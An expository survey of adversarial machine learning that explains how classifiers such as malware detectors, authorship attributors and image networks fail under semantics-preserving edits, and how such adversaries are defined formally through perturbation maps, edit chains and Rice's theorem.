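# Robustness of classifiers to semantics-preserving adversarial edits, and its cost in accuracy

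## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and edits that keep a program's behaviour

A semantics-preserving edit changes an input without changing its behaviour or meaning, as when a programmer replaces a for-loop with an equivalent while-loop or a writer swaps a word for a synonym. Classifiers, which are machine-learning systems that sort inputs such as programs or texts into categories, often change their answer after such an edit, even though the correct category is the same. An adversary, such as a malware author, can search for edits that cause a wrong answer. Researchers want to describe such adversaries precisely, find out which classifiers can withstand them, and measure how much accuracy those classifiers lose on unedited inputs. This work is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

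### A detector and its adversary

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a malware detector returns "malicious" or "harmless", and an authorship attribution system returns a programmer's name. During training, an algorithm uses examples with known labels to adjust the classifier's numerical parameters. It tries to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predicted labels depart from the known ones. Theorists usually treat the training examples and the inputs the classifier receives after deployment as independent draws from one data distribution D, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and testers estimate it on examples kept out of training.

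*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A detector works from a list of a program's library calls, which are requests to ready-made code for jobs such as opening a file. Two of these calls do the same job, but call A is openly available and call B requires authentication. Malware authors mostly use A because it is easier, so a learning algorithm will treat A as a strong sign of malware. A malware author who can get past the authentication can use B instead.

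Suppose that 100 programs use call A, 80 of them malicious, and another 100 use call B, 20 of them malicious. A detector that flags a program exactly when it contains call A is right about 160 of the 200, a standard accuracy of 80%. Then every malware author who used A switches to B, without changing what the programs do. The detector now misses all 100 malicious programs and still raises its 20 false alarms, so it is right about only 80 programs, or 40%. A detector that ignored the difference between A and B would be unaffected by the switch, but it would lose a clue that is informative as long as nobody switches.

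This is a test-time attack, also called an evasion attack, in which the adversary changes only the inputs to a trained classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Most analyses of evasion assume that the adversary knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters and any defence built into it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this white-box assumption as the most common setting for evaluations of robustness. It is unrealistic for most attackers. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that adversaries rarely have perfect knowledge and must learn about a classifier by observing and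 probing it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) justifies assuming an adversary with full knowledge by appealing to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which a system must stay secure even when its design is public. A classifier that withstands a fully informed adversary also withstands one who knows less, but a classifier that withstands the less informed adversary may not withstand the fully informed one. Published defences bear this out. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that circumvented thirteen defences by designing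 attacks around each one. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, accordingly treat white-box results as empirical upper bounds on the damage an attack can do. These bounds are only empirical because an attack algorithm's failure to find a damaging input does not prove that none exists.

Biggio and Roli also argue that even "black-box" attackers, who supposedly know nothing about the classifier, know what task it performs and need some idea of the features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program will not help it evade a detector that analyses the program's behaviour as it runs.

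### Small perturbations of images

Much of the mathematics of test-time attacks was developed for images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated an image as a vector x of pixel values between 0 and 1 and searched for the smallest vector r that made the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They succeeded for every network and every sample they studied, producing altered images that people could hardly tell from the originals, which they called adversarial examples. In one set of images, an average distortion of about 0.0065 made the network label every image an ostrich.

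Random noise harms a classifier far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

This adversary is usually modelled as having a limit on the size of its edits. A norm measures a vector's length, and the most common one in this work is the maximum norm ‖·‖∞, which measures an edit by its largest change to any single entry. A norm-bounded perturbation turns x into some z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel changes by more than ε. In the best-known illustration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The same kind of limit is still the standard choice for images in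 *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how such small changes can matter. The classifier multiplies each of the n entries of x by a weight and adds up the results. The adversary shifts every entry by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. No entry changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with n. For an image of 150,000 numbers and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 1,050 times the average magnitude of the weights. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. Theorists are still working on the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

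The size limit also stands in for sameness of meaning. Szegedy and colleagues expected classifiers to be robust because a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. If z is within ε of x, then z has the same correct label as x, so a classifier that labels x correctly but gives z a different label has made a mistake. Pictures further apart than ε can still show the same kind of object.

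The main defence against these perturbations is adversarial training, which means training on the most damaging altered versions of the examples that an attack algorithm can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

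Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, L for the loss and S for the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, in which the adversary adds to each input the allowed change that makes the loss on that input largest. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these losses as small as possible. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any input from D has an allowed change that fools the classifier.

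A training algorithm only approximates the inner maximum, so the quality of the defence depends on the quality of the attack used in training. The approximation is fairly good for images, because the gradient of the loss (its rate of change with respect to each pixel) shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a simple one-step gradient attack, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested it against the same attack, so the result is little evidence of robustness to stronger ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri judge that adversarial training has arguably been the most successful defence in practice, though it usually lowers standard accuracy somewhat.

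### Why a size limit is the wrong limit for software

The min-max formula allows S to include large changes, and for programs it should. Wang and colleagues note that a malware author can build the same function out of different calls, or bundle the malware with a video game, which gives the classifier a drastically different input but does the same harm. They also apply three edits to a short C++ program: a for-loop becomes a while-loop, one printing command becomes another, and the numbers 0 and 1 become the words "false" and "true". A chain of such edits can change most lines of a program without changing what it does.

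Conversely, a small edit can change a program's behaviour. Replacing "<" with "<=" in a loop's condition adds only one character, but the loop may then run one step too far and crash the program.

The norms fit the detector with calls A and B badly. Its input is a vector with one entry per library call, which is 1 if the program contains the call and 0 if not. In the collection of Windows programs that Wang and colleagues used, the vector has 22,761 entries. Switching from A to B turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. In the maximum norm this change has size 1, as does every other change to the vector. A limit on the size of edits therefore either rules out all of them, if it is below 1, or allows any program to be turned into any other.

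Counting the changed entries is more discriminating, but it still doesn't measure whether a program's behaviour has changed. A program with 40 replaceable calls can differ from its original in 80 entries and behave identically. Deleting the one call that sends stolen passwords to the attacker changes only a single entry, but the program is no longer the same malware. Windows has many interchangeable calls; Wang and colleagues compiled nearly 2,000 groups of them.

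So the set S has to come from knowledge of which edits preserve behaviour. This makes the inner maximisation harder, because the adversary's options no longer form a smooth region around x and the attack algorithm has to search a very large number of combinations of separate edits. Wang and colleagues add that graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, cannot rewrite programs.

### Problem space and feature space

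A classifier does arithmetic on vectors, so a program must be converted into a vector before it can be classified. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary. The problem space, or input space, is the set of real objects to classify, such as programs or documents. The feature space is the set of numerical vectors that the classifier computes from them. A feature mapping φ takes an object p and returns its vector φ(p), and the classifier bases its label on φ(p) alone. The distinction between the two spaces matters little for digital pictures because they already consist of numbers, so an adversary who has found a suitable vector of pixel values has also found a picture.

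For software, that step usually fails because φ has no inverse. In the running example, φ keeps only the set of calls and drops their order, their arguments and everything else in the program, so a huge number of different programs share the same vector. Some vectors may not correspond to any working program, for instance when they include one call but leave out another that it needs to be useful.

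A mapping without an inverse can still be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its input. An attacker can then propagate the gradient of the loss back through the mapping to the object itself, as with the inner layers of an image network. This is rarely possible with software, because a program either contains a call or does not, and so cannot be changed smoothly.

An attacker who starts from a desired feature vector must therefore look for a real program whose features come close to it, and that program will also have features the attacker didn't choose. For example, adding a library call requires supplying valid parameters and importing whatever the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features, and they may raise or lower the classifier's score.

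This distinction affects how to read almost any measurement of robustness in this field. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for one in problem space. A detector can therefore fail a test on feature vectors even though no real program would produce the failure. The proof of necessity assumes that the feature-space constraints cover everything the real edits can do. A test that only lets the adversary add calls doesn't meet this assumption, because it never includes the switch from A to B, and a detector could pass it and still be vulnerable to that switch.

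### From spam filters to program classifiers

Accounts of the field often begin with the image results of 2013 and the rush of work that followed. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and put the start in 2004, with spam. (Vassilev and colleagues go back further still, to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988.)

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) is closer to the problem of program edits than most of the image literature. It models spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email takes effort, and the spammer stops when the effort outweighs the benefit of getting the email delivered. This limits the spammer's effort but doesn't measure how similar the edited email is to the original. In one version of the game, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and could replace up to 20 per email. The filter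 was naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. It missed 94 of 481 spam emails when they were unaltered and 408 after the synonym swaps. A filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 164.

This experiment gave both sides generous information, since the spammer knew the filter and the improved filter relied on knowing the spammer's costs and method. Replacing a word with a synonym from a database is also only a rough guarantee that the email keeps its meaning. Even so, this adversary is recognisably the same as the one with calls A and B. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by sending it queries.

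In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find adversarial inputs efficiently, and researchers turned to images and limits on the size of the perturbation. Work on programs returned to the older kind of adversary. Wang and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues, who in 2017 evaded malware detectors by adding redundant features to programs, and Quiring and colleagues, who in 2019 misled authorship attribution with semantics-preserving edits of source code. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, but only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space.

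## What it means for an edit to preserve semantics

"Semantics-preserving" can mean that an edit leaves a program's behaviour, a reader's understanding of a text, or the correct label unchanged. A changed answer is a sure sign that the classifier has made a mistake only if the correct label is unchanged. Researchers mostly check behaviour or meaning instead, because a reliable way to check the label would make the classifier unnecessary.

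### Behaviour, meaning and label

Behaviour has the cleanest definition. Two programs behave the same if, on every input, either both finish with the same output or both run forever. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a version that suits computer-checked proofs. A program receives an input and a budget of steps, and returns either an output or a sign that it has not finished. Two programs are equivalent if, for every input, they return the same thing under all sufficiently large budgets. Neither speed nor the way the code looks affects equivalence.

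A for-loop and the matching while-loop can meet this standard. In C++, a "continue" statement skips the rest of the loop's body. A for-loop still advances its counter after that, but a while-loop that advances its counter at the end of its body skips that step and may never finish. If the programmer handles this case, both versions behave the same, a colleague would read them the same way, and the edit doesn't change whether the program is malware.

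Several edits described as semantics-preserving preserve semantics only loosely. Wang and colleagues took their source-code edits from the attack on authorship attribution by Quiring and colleagues. One edit replaces the number type "float" with "double", which stores more digits, so a program that prints the result of a long calculation may print different final digits. Another makes a program read from standard input, usually the keyboard, instead of from a file, so the edited program ignores the file if it is run in the old way. Neither change in behavior matters much to someone who wants to know who wrote a solution to a programming contest.

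Wang and colleagues left out function inlining, which copies a function's commands into the places that call it and then deletes the function. They consider it "hardly semantics-preserving". Inlining is harmless in a single-file contest entry, but in a large project, other scripts may import the deleted function and will fail when they call it. Whether inlining preserves semantics therefore depends on whether one compares the behaviour of the file or of the whole project.

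A synonym swap in ordinary text has to be judged by meaning and label, because the text has no behaviour to compare. If a spammer replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", the email is still spam. In a product review, "cheap" may be a complaint about quality, so a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable may be right to change its answer after the same swap. If the task is to identify the writer, the choice between the two words is evidence of who wrote the text.

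The difference between a program's behaviour and its label is clearest in authorship attribution, where the label records who wrote the program. Renaming all the variables changes neither the author nor the behaviour, but it can remove much of the evidence of authorship. In the renaming edit that Quiring and colleagues used, the attacker studies another programmer's code and adopts that programmer's names. Wang and colleagues also excluded this edit because it can "significantly obscure the ground truth". They add that an attacker may know the imitated programmer's habits better than the classifier's developer does, which makes evasion inevitable.

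Their data set shows why behaviour would be a poor standard here. It contains solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight contest problems. Correct solutions to the same problem mostly behave alike, since they all give acceptable answers to the same inputs. A classifier that gave one label to all programs with the same behaviour would name the same programmer for all 204 solutions to a problem and be right about one of them, an accuracy of about 0.5%.

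For malware, the label is more closely tied to behaviour, but neither determines the other. Cohen, in *Computer Viruses* (1987), defined a virus as a program that inserts a copy of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. He showed that two versions of a virus can behave differently and both be viruses. The same behaviour can also deserve different labels. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner wants, or a nuisance that the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for something else.

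### Rice's theorem and what it implies for classifiers

Even where behaviour is the right standard, no algorithm can check it in every case. Program equivalence is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair. Cohen proved this by supposing that a procedure D always recognises equivalence. He described two programs, P₁ and P₂, that are identical except for one instruction. Each runs D on the pair and then acts so that D's answer is wrong. If D reports that they are equivalent, P₁ prints 1 and P₂ prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If D reports a difference, neither prints anything, so they are equivalent.

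Virus detection is undecidable too, and Evans derives this from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Take any program P and append instructions that infect a file. The combined program infects something exactly when P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. (P might itself be a virus that never finishes, so Evans first redirects its file operations to temporary copies.)

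Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about program behaviour. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if programs that behave the same either all have it or all lack it. Printing a number is a semantic property, but containing a for-loop is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

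Suppose that a classifier f always returns a label, and that f(p) = f(q) whenever programs p and q behave the same.

1. Suppose f is not constant. Then there are programs a and b with f(a) ≠ f(b).
2. Consider the property "f gives this program the same label as b". Program b has it and program a does not, so it is non-trivial.
3. The property is semantic, because f gives equal labels to programs that behave the same.
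4. An algorithm decides it: run f on the program and compare the result with f(b).
5. Rice's theorem says that no such algorithm exists. So f is constant, and gives every program the same label.

Brossard's proof of the theorem, which he checked in the proof assistant Rocq, makes the contradiction more concrete. Adapted to a classifier, it runs as follows. Take any polynomial D with integer coefficients and write two programs, S_a and S_b. Both try out non-negative whole numbers for the unknowns of D, one combination after another, until D equals zero. If that happens, S_a goes on to behave like a, and S_b like b. If D has no solution, both search forever. This gives

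$$f(S_a)\neq f(S_b)\iff D \text{ has a solution.}$$

If the polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, S_a and S_b get different labels, those of a and b respectively. If it has none, S_a and S_b behave the same and get the same label. Running f on S_a and S_b would therefore determine whether any such equation has a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm solves it.

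The malware literature usually states the limit in terms of correct detection. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) cites Cohen's work among its grounds for concluding that "no ideal malware detector exists". The argument about f is stronger in one respect, because it doesn't assume that f labels any program correctly. If f gives the same label to programs that behave the same way, it must be constant. A constant classifier is perfectly robust, but it would label only 100 of the 200 programs in the earlier example correctly, since half of them are malicious.

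The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which, as Evans points out, real computers don't have. In principle, one could find out whether a program halts on a real computer by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. But that is little help in practice, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states.

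Any non-constant classifier must give different labels to some pair of equivalent programs, but the theorem doesn't show that such pairs are common, or that an adversary can edit a particular piece of malware into an equivalent program that gets a different label. Evans similarly points out that detectors must be wrong about some programs but may still be right nearly all the time.

### Naming the edits

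Workable definitions list a limited set of edits. For each kind of edit, researchers have to argue only once that it preserves behaviour whenever its conditions hold. Any sequence of edits that meet their conditions then preserves behaviour too.

No list of this kind can connect every program to all its equivalents. If one did, we could use it to solve the halting problem. Given a program p that needs no input, we would run p while searching every chain of edits that starts from p for one that ends in a bare infinite loop. Either p finishes, or it is equivalent to the infinite loop and the search eventually finds a chain. A classifier that withstands every edit on its list may therefore still change its answer on an equivalent program that the list can't reach.

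Dalla Preda and colleagues define an obfuscation as a transformation that disguises code while keeping its malicious behaviour. They call a detector complete for an obfuscation if it flags every program that contains malware disguised in that way, and sound if it flags only such programs. In a later version under the same title, Dalla Preda (2008) reports that standard signature matching, which looks for known sequences of code, is generally sound but not complete. A detector designed by Christodorescu and colleagues is complete for several common obfuscations, while one by Kinder and colleagues is complete for only some of those.

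These guarantees also depend on the tools that process a program before the detector examines it. Many detectors need a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run, and Dalla Preda and colleagues assume in their proofs that this map is perfect. They acknowledge that even turning machine code back into readable instructions can be difficult. In practice, an edit on the list could therefore still defeat a detector by confusing the tool that builds the map.

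They also require disguised malware to be equivalent to the original only "up to some notion of equivalence", which leaves room for judgement. Under a strict comparison, the two library calls in the earlier example would be different, since call B requires authentication and call A does not. They count as interchangeable because an attacker who can get past the authentication can do the same job with either.

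In authorship attribution, whether an edit preserves the correct label is a judgement about style. Wang and colleagues kept 35 of the 42 editing options in the attack by Quiring and colleagues. They argue, following Quiring and colleagues, that the correct label stays the same because the edits affect only generic features and leave an author's signature fundamentally intact. That is plausible for most programmers and most loops, but it would be wrong for a programmer whose colleagues recognise their code by its lack of for-loops.

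### Testing for equivalence

Attackers who alter real programs often have no proof that an edit is safe. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that equivalence is undecidable and replace it with agreement on a suite of automated tests, which they write as Υ. A program z and its edited version z′ count as equivalent relative to Υ if

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau}=[\![z']\!]^{\tau}\quad\text{for every test }\tau\in\Upsilon,$$

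where ⟦z⟧^τ stands for what z does during test τ. A typical test gives both programs the same input and checks that they produce exactly the same output. A stricter one may require them to carry out the same sequence of instructions, which matters if the adversary also has to get past a detector that monitors programs as they run. Preserved semantics is one of several constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues place on a realistic attack, along with, for example, plausibility to a human inspector.

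If every test has a time limit, a computer can check this kind of equivalence. A classifier can give equivalent programs the same label without being constant, for instance by basing its label on the test results alone. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because two programs that behave the same but run at different speeds can get different test results under a time limit.

Testing can miss a difference between two programs if it appears only on inputs that nobody tried. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. A modest random sample will probably expose a difference that affects one input in a hundred, but it will almost certainly miss one that depends on a single value, such as when an edit breaks a program only at the largest number it can store.

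Malware often has rare triggers. One of Cohen's example viruses does no damage until a set date has passed, so tests run before then would not show what the damage is or whether an edit had disabled it. He also describes tampering with a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. When the tampered compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in for the compiler's author. A test suite that never compiles the login program would show no difference between the tampered compiler and a clean one.

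Ordinary bugs can also escape heavy testing. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites Suricata, an open-source system for detecting network intrusions. Its developers and others had fuzzed it for years, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Yet a one-line division by zero, which an attacker could have used to disable the system, was found only when someone audited the code by hand.

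In a study of attacks, a weak test suite makes classifiers look more fragile than they are, because the researchers may count a broken program as malware that escaped detection. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that the edits in an earlier attack on Android malware, by Yang and colleagues, significantly altered the programs' semantics, which could explain why so many of the edited apps failed. In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, taken from harmless apps, to avoid interfering with the malicious functions.

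### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier can also err by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues called inputs that expose this error "invariance adversarial examples". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied them in images, where researchers used a limit ε on the size of a change as a proxy for unchanged meaning.

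Write O(x) for the label that people would give to x, and start from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly. The familiar kind of adversarial example, which Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity-based, is an x* within ε of x with f(x*) ≠ f(x). It counts as an error on the assumption that O(x*) = O(x). An invariance-based example is an x* within ε of x for which

$$f(x^*)=f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad O(x^*)\neq O(x),$$

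and which people still recognise as belonging to some class. Jacobsen and colleagues had set no limit on the size of the change and had looked at a network's internal layers. Tramèr and colleagues look only at the final label, so they need the limit. Without it, any ordinary 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an attack on every 8 in the data.

Their main argument is that with a badly chosen measure of distance, no ε rules out both errors. For the earlier detector that works from a list of library calls, distance could be the number of changed entries. Then 40 harmless swaps change 80 entries, while deleting the one harmful call changes only one. An ε below 80 doesn't cover the swaps, so they may still fool the detector. Raising ε to 80 or more covers them, but it also forces the detector to keep its answer when the harmful call is gone.

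Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a fully reliable measure of distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every input perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

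The argument shows a limit on what a guarantee in terms of ε can achieve. It doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the two errors, since a classifier that always agreed with O would make neither.

The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, because in 2020 it was the only image data set on which anyone could train strongly robust models. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm found a similar image of a different digit, shifted and rotated it slightly to fit, and used the differences to alter the original. One version limited the number of pixels changed, and the other limited the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand under each limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image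 agreed on a new digit.

The version that changed few pixels succeeded on 55 of the 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average in each success. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of images and the hand-made changes on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%, respectively. People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so careless reading does not explain the new labels.

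Tramèr and colleagues then ran classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. When few pixels had changed, an undefended network's predictions matched the new labels 80% of the time, and those of five defended models matched 27% to 58% of the time. At 0.4 per pixel, the match rate was 51% for the undefended network and 8% to 27% for the defended models. Some of these percentages come from a few dozen images, and not every defence was designed for the kind or size of change tested. Even so, every defended model did worse than the undefended one in every comparison.

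A model by Zhang and colleagues came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, it would give the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that the original label was correct for every image within the limit.

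Most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.4 is large. It can turn a black pixel mid-grey, and enough grey pixels form a new stroke that people can read. Rounding every pixel to pure black or white would erase the stroke, so a classifier that effectively does this is very robust but misses the new digit.

Such a model can still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which the sign of one feature, always +½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature, +1 or −1, need not match the label but nearly always does in the cleaned-up data that researchers use for training and testing. A classifier that relies only on the second feature withstands changes of up to 0.99 and is nearly always right on that data. But a change of just over ½ to the first feature reverses the true label without changing the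 classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature of this kind. It helps to identify 8s, even under changes of 0.4, but is surely a poor guide in general to whether a digit is an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the larger the changes a model had learned to withstand through adversarial training, the less often it agreed with people on the invariance-based images. This is unsurprising when the changes are large enough to turn one digit into another, since the training then rewards wrong answers. But models trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were also more vulnerable than an undefended network, which doesn't follow from the argument about distance. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the vulnerability, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

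If a list of permitted edits includes one that changes the correct label, a classifier that is robust to the whole list must mislabel some inputs. In text, synonym swaps that each look harmless can change the label when they are chained. "Hard" can mean "difficult", "difficult" can mean "awkward", and "awkward" can mean "clumsy", so an adversary with unlimited swaps can change "a hard worker" to "a clumsy worker". A classifier that is robust to all such chains must give both phrases the same label. Edits that don't change the correct label can still remove useful evidence. An authorship classifier that withstands every renaming of variables has to ignore their names, even when the names are good evidence and nobody has changed them.

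## How the adversary is defined formally

The most general definition of an adversary specifies which inputs it may substitute for each input. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) represents this as a perturbation map U, which sends each input x to the set U(x) of its possible replacements. The only condition is that U(x) is never empty. The replacements need not resemble x, there may be infinitely many of them, and an adversary that can turn x into z may be unable to turn z back into x. U(x) may also exclude x itself, if the adversary has to change something.

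They measure how badly a classifier f does against this adversary by its robust risk:

$$R_U(f;D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbb{1}[f(z)\neq y]\Big]$$

The indicator 𝟙[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The supremum is therefore 1 if f gives at least one replacement a label other than y. Its average over the data is the probability that an input has at least one replacement that f gets wrong. The formula does not account for how hard that replacement is to find, so it describes an adversary with unlimited computing power.

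If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. If U(x) contains every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the adversary is the norm-bounded one used in work on images. For software, U has to match the edits a programmer can make to a program.

### Edits in chains

Wang and colleagues build U from single edits. Their relation R contains the pair (x, z), written x → z, whenever one allowed edit turns x into z. For a set of programs and a list of edits, R contains (p, t(p)) for every program p and every edit t on the list.

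An adversary can keep editing, so what matters is which inputs lie at the end of some chain of edits. An earlier version of the work, by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, spells this out. The adversary can reach z from x, written x →* z, if x = z or if there are inputs z₀ to z_k with

$$x=z_0\to z_1\to\cdots\to z_k=z.$$

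The relation →* is the reflexive-transitive closure of →. It is reflexive because every input reaches itself, and transitive because two chains joined end to end make another chain. The reachable set of x consists of every z with x →* z, and a relational adversary is one whose U(x) is this set.

Let p₀ be the short C++ program from the first section. Changing its for-loop to a while-loop gives p₁, then changing the printing command gives p₂, and then changing 0 and 1 to "false" and "true" gives p₃, so p₀ → p₁ → p₂ → p₃. The pair (p₀, p₃) is not in R, since no single edit makes all three changes, but p₀ →* p₃ holds. If the list contains no edits in the opposite direction, p₁ reaches itself, p₂ and p₃, and p₃ reaches none of the other three.

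This chain is one path through a larger graph. The three edits affect different parts of the program, so an adversary could apply any subset of them and produce eight versions, counting the original. Wang and colleagues point out that such numbers grow exponentially, since a program with n library calls, each with k interchangeable forms, has kⁿ variants. With 20 calls and three forms of each, that is about 3.5 billion. An edit that inserts an unused statement makes the reachable set infinite, because the adversary can repeat it any number of times.

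Relations can also be one-way. In one that Wang and colleagues use for malware, the adversary may add library calls but not remove any, so entries of the feature vector can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A program with 100 of the 22,761 calls in their data can reach 2^22,661 vectors, including its own.

Some perturbation maps don't come from any relation. A reachable set U(x) always contains x, and if it contains z, it also contains everything in U(z). The norm-bounded map lacks the second property, because two steps of size ε can lead to a point 2ε away. If R contained all pairs of images that differ by at most 0.007 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, a chain of 143 steps could turn any image into any other, and only a constant classifier would be robust. Allowing unlimited edits makes sense only if each edit preserves the relevant property exactly. If each edit preserves it only approximately,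 as with synonyms, the small losses add up along the chain.

### A limit on the number of edits

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, limit how many edits the adversary can chain together. They studied neural networks that read the body of a function and suggest a name for it. One network correctly named a Java function "indexOfTarget", but changed its answer to "search" after some logging statements were added.

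Many of their edits need a parameter, such as the new name for a variable. A sequence q consists of k edits with their parameters, q(x) is the program that results from applying them to x, and Qᵏ is the set of all such sequences. The k-adversary looks for the sequence that makes the loss largest:

$$\max_{q\in Q^k} L(\theta, q(x), y)$$

As before, θ stands for the network's parameters. The corresponding perturbation map has U(x) = {q(x) : q ∈ Qᵏ}.

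Under a literal reading of the definition, this adversary makes exactly k edits, so the unaltered program may not belong to U(x) when k = 1. In an appendix proof, Ramakrishnan and colleagues add an edit that does nothing, which lets the adversary make up to k edits that change the program. U(x) then grows as k grows, and an input belongs to the relational adversary's reachable set exactly when it belongs to U(x) for some k.

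The number of edits, k, is a rough measure of the adversary's effort but a poor measure of how much the program changes. Renaming one local variable counts as one edit, and so does wrapping a function's whole body in error-handling code.

One reason to keep k small is that the number of possible edit sequences grows quickly with k. The eight kinds of edit that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used can form 32,768 sequences of length five, not counting the choice of parameters. A single edit that renames a function's three arguments, with 5,000 words to choose from, has 125 billion possible parameter settings.

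They also prove that the search is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses finite automata, which read a string letter by letter, moving between a fixed number of states, and accept the string if they finish in a state designated as accepting. Given m automata, the proof constructs a program with m variables, each recording the current state of one automaton. Apart from the edit that does nothing, the only edit takes a letter as its parameter and updates each variable to the state its automaton enters after reading that letter. The loss is 1 if every variable records an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can therefore raise the loss to 1 exactly when there is a string that all m automata accept, and deciding whether such a string exists is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

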